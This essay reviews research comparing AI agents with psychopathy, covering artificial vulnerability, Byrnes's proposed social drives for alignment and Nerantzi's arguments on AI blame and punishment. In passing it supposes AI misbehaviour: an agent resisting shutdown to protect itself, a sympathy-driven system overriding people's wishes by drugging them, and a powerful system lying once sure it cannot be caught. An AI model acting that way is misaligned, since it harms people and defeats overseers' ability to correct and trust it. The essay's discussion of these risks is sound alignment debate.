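In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio, Jonas Kaplan and others argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising and imitating emotions, which produces what people fear in a psychopath, the ability to understand others without caring about them. They proposed giving artificial agents something like vulnerability, a condition of their own that can go well or badly, so that they could represent another's suffering in terms of their own. This extends the view of emotion that Damasio developed from patients such as EVR.

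The proposal identifies a real gap, but an agent that shares someone's distress may only want it to stop, like the boy in Blair's theory who can cover his ears when his sister cries. Vulnerability could also make an agent more dangerous. Bostrom's agents protect themselves only as far as their task requires, whereas an agent with a condition of its own to protect might resist being switched off for its own sake. And if researchers cannot tell whether an agent feels anything, they cannot tell whether they have created something that suffers.

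Byrnes starts instead from the drives that make people kind. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his theory that the brain consists of a learning system and a steering system. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he asks which parts of the human reward system an AI designer should copy. One part to copy is sympathy, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's pain unpleasant. He would leave out the drives that make people want to provoke enemies or enjoy their suffering.

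Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be disastrous in a very powerful system. If the system wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce pain, its most efficient plan might be to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. An agent can care about people's feelings and still override everything else they want. Byrnes would add a drive for approval, which in people grows into pride, honesty and respect for others' wishes.

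He also sees a danger in relying on approval. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A system far more powerful than people might be certain that nobody would ever catch it, and could then lose that restraint. But he also points out that people try to live up to the standards of those who could never catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and he remains unsure which side is right. The history of psychopathy treatment gives some reason to worry, because some of the more successful programmes worked partly by rewarding good behaviour, which requires someone strong enough to control the rewards.

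Another problem is deciding who deserves concern. People sympathize with pets and sometimes with teddy bears, but not with enemies. Byrnes fears that an artificial agent might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of toys. Psychologists usually test psychopathic people with pictures of human beings, so their studies give little guidance on this problem.

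### Who is responsible for the harm

Nerantzi is mainly interested in what the comparison implies for blame and punishment. Most writers on AI think that AI agents are neither morally nor criminally responsible, partly because they have no moral emotions. Yet most legal systems hold psychopathic people responsible. She argues that someone who excuses an AI agent because it lacks moral emotions has a reason to reconsider punishing psychopathic people who lack them too. Conversely, if the law is right to convict people without moral emotions, lacking them can't by itself exempt an AI agent.

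Her argument about AI is sound but, as she acknowledges, modest. Removing one obstacle to holding AI agents responsible leaves others, such as their apparent lack of consciousness. Her argument about psychopathic people is weaker. Writers excuse AI agents for several reasons and would still excuse them without the one about moral emotions, so their excusing AI agents doesn't show that moral emotions are what matters. The evidence that psychopathic people lack moral emotions entirely, rather than having weaker ones, is also poor.

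She also asks what punishment could mean to something that cannot suffer. She cites a study linking psychopathic traits to higher pain tolerance, and suggests that the law might need penalties that work through calculation alone, as fines do. But tolerating pain well is very different from being unable to suffer, and psychopathic prisoners generally want to be released.

Some lawyers compare AI agents with corporations, which can be convicted of crimes in many countries even though they feel nothing. A fine on a corporation works because it costs the owners money and gives the managers a reason to change what the company does. To work, a fine on an AI agent would likewise have to reach the people who built or deployed it. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, whom Nerantzi cites, think the law could find a way to convict an AI agent, but that punishing it would achieve nothing.
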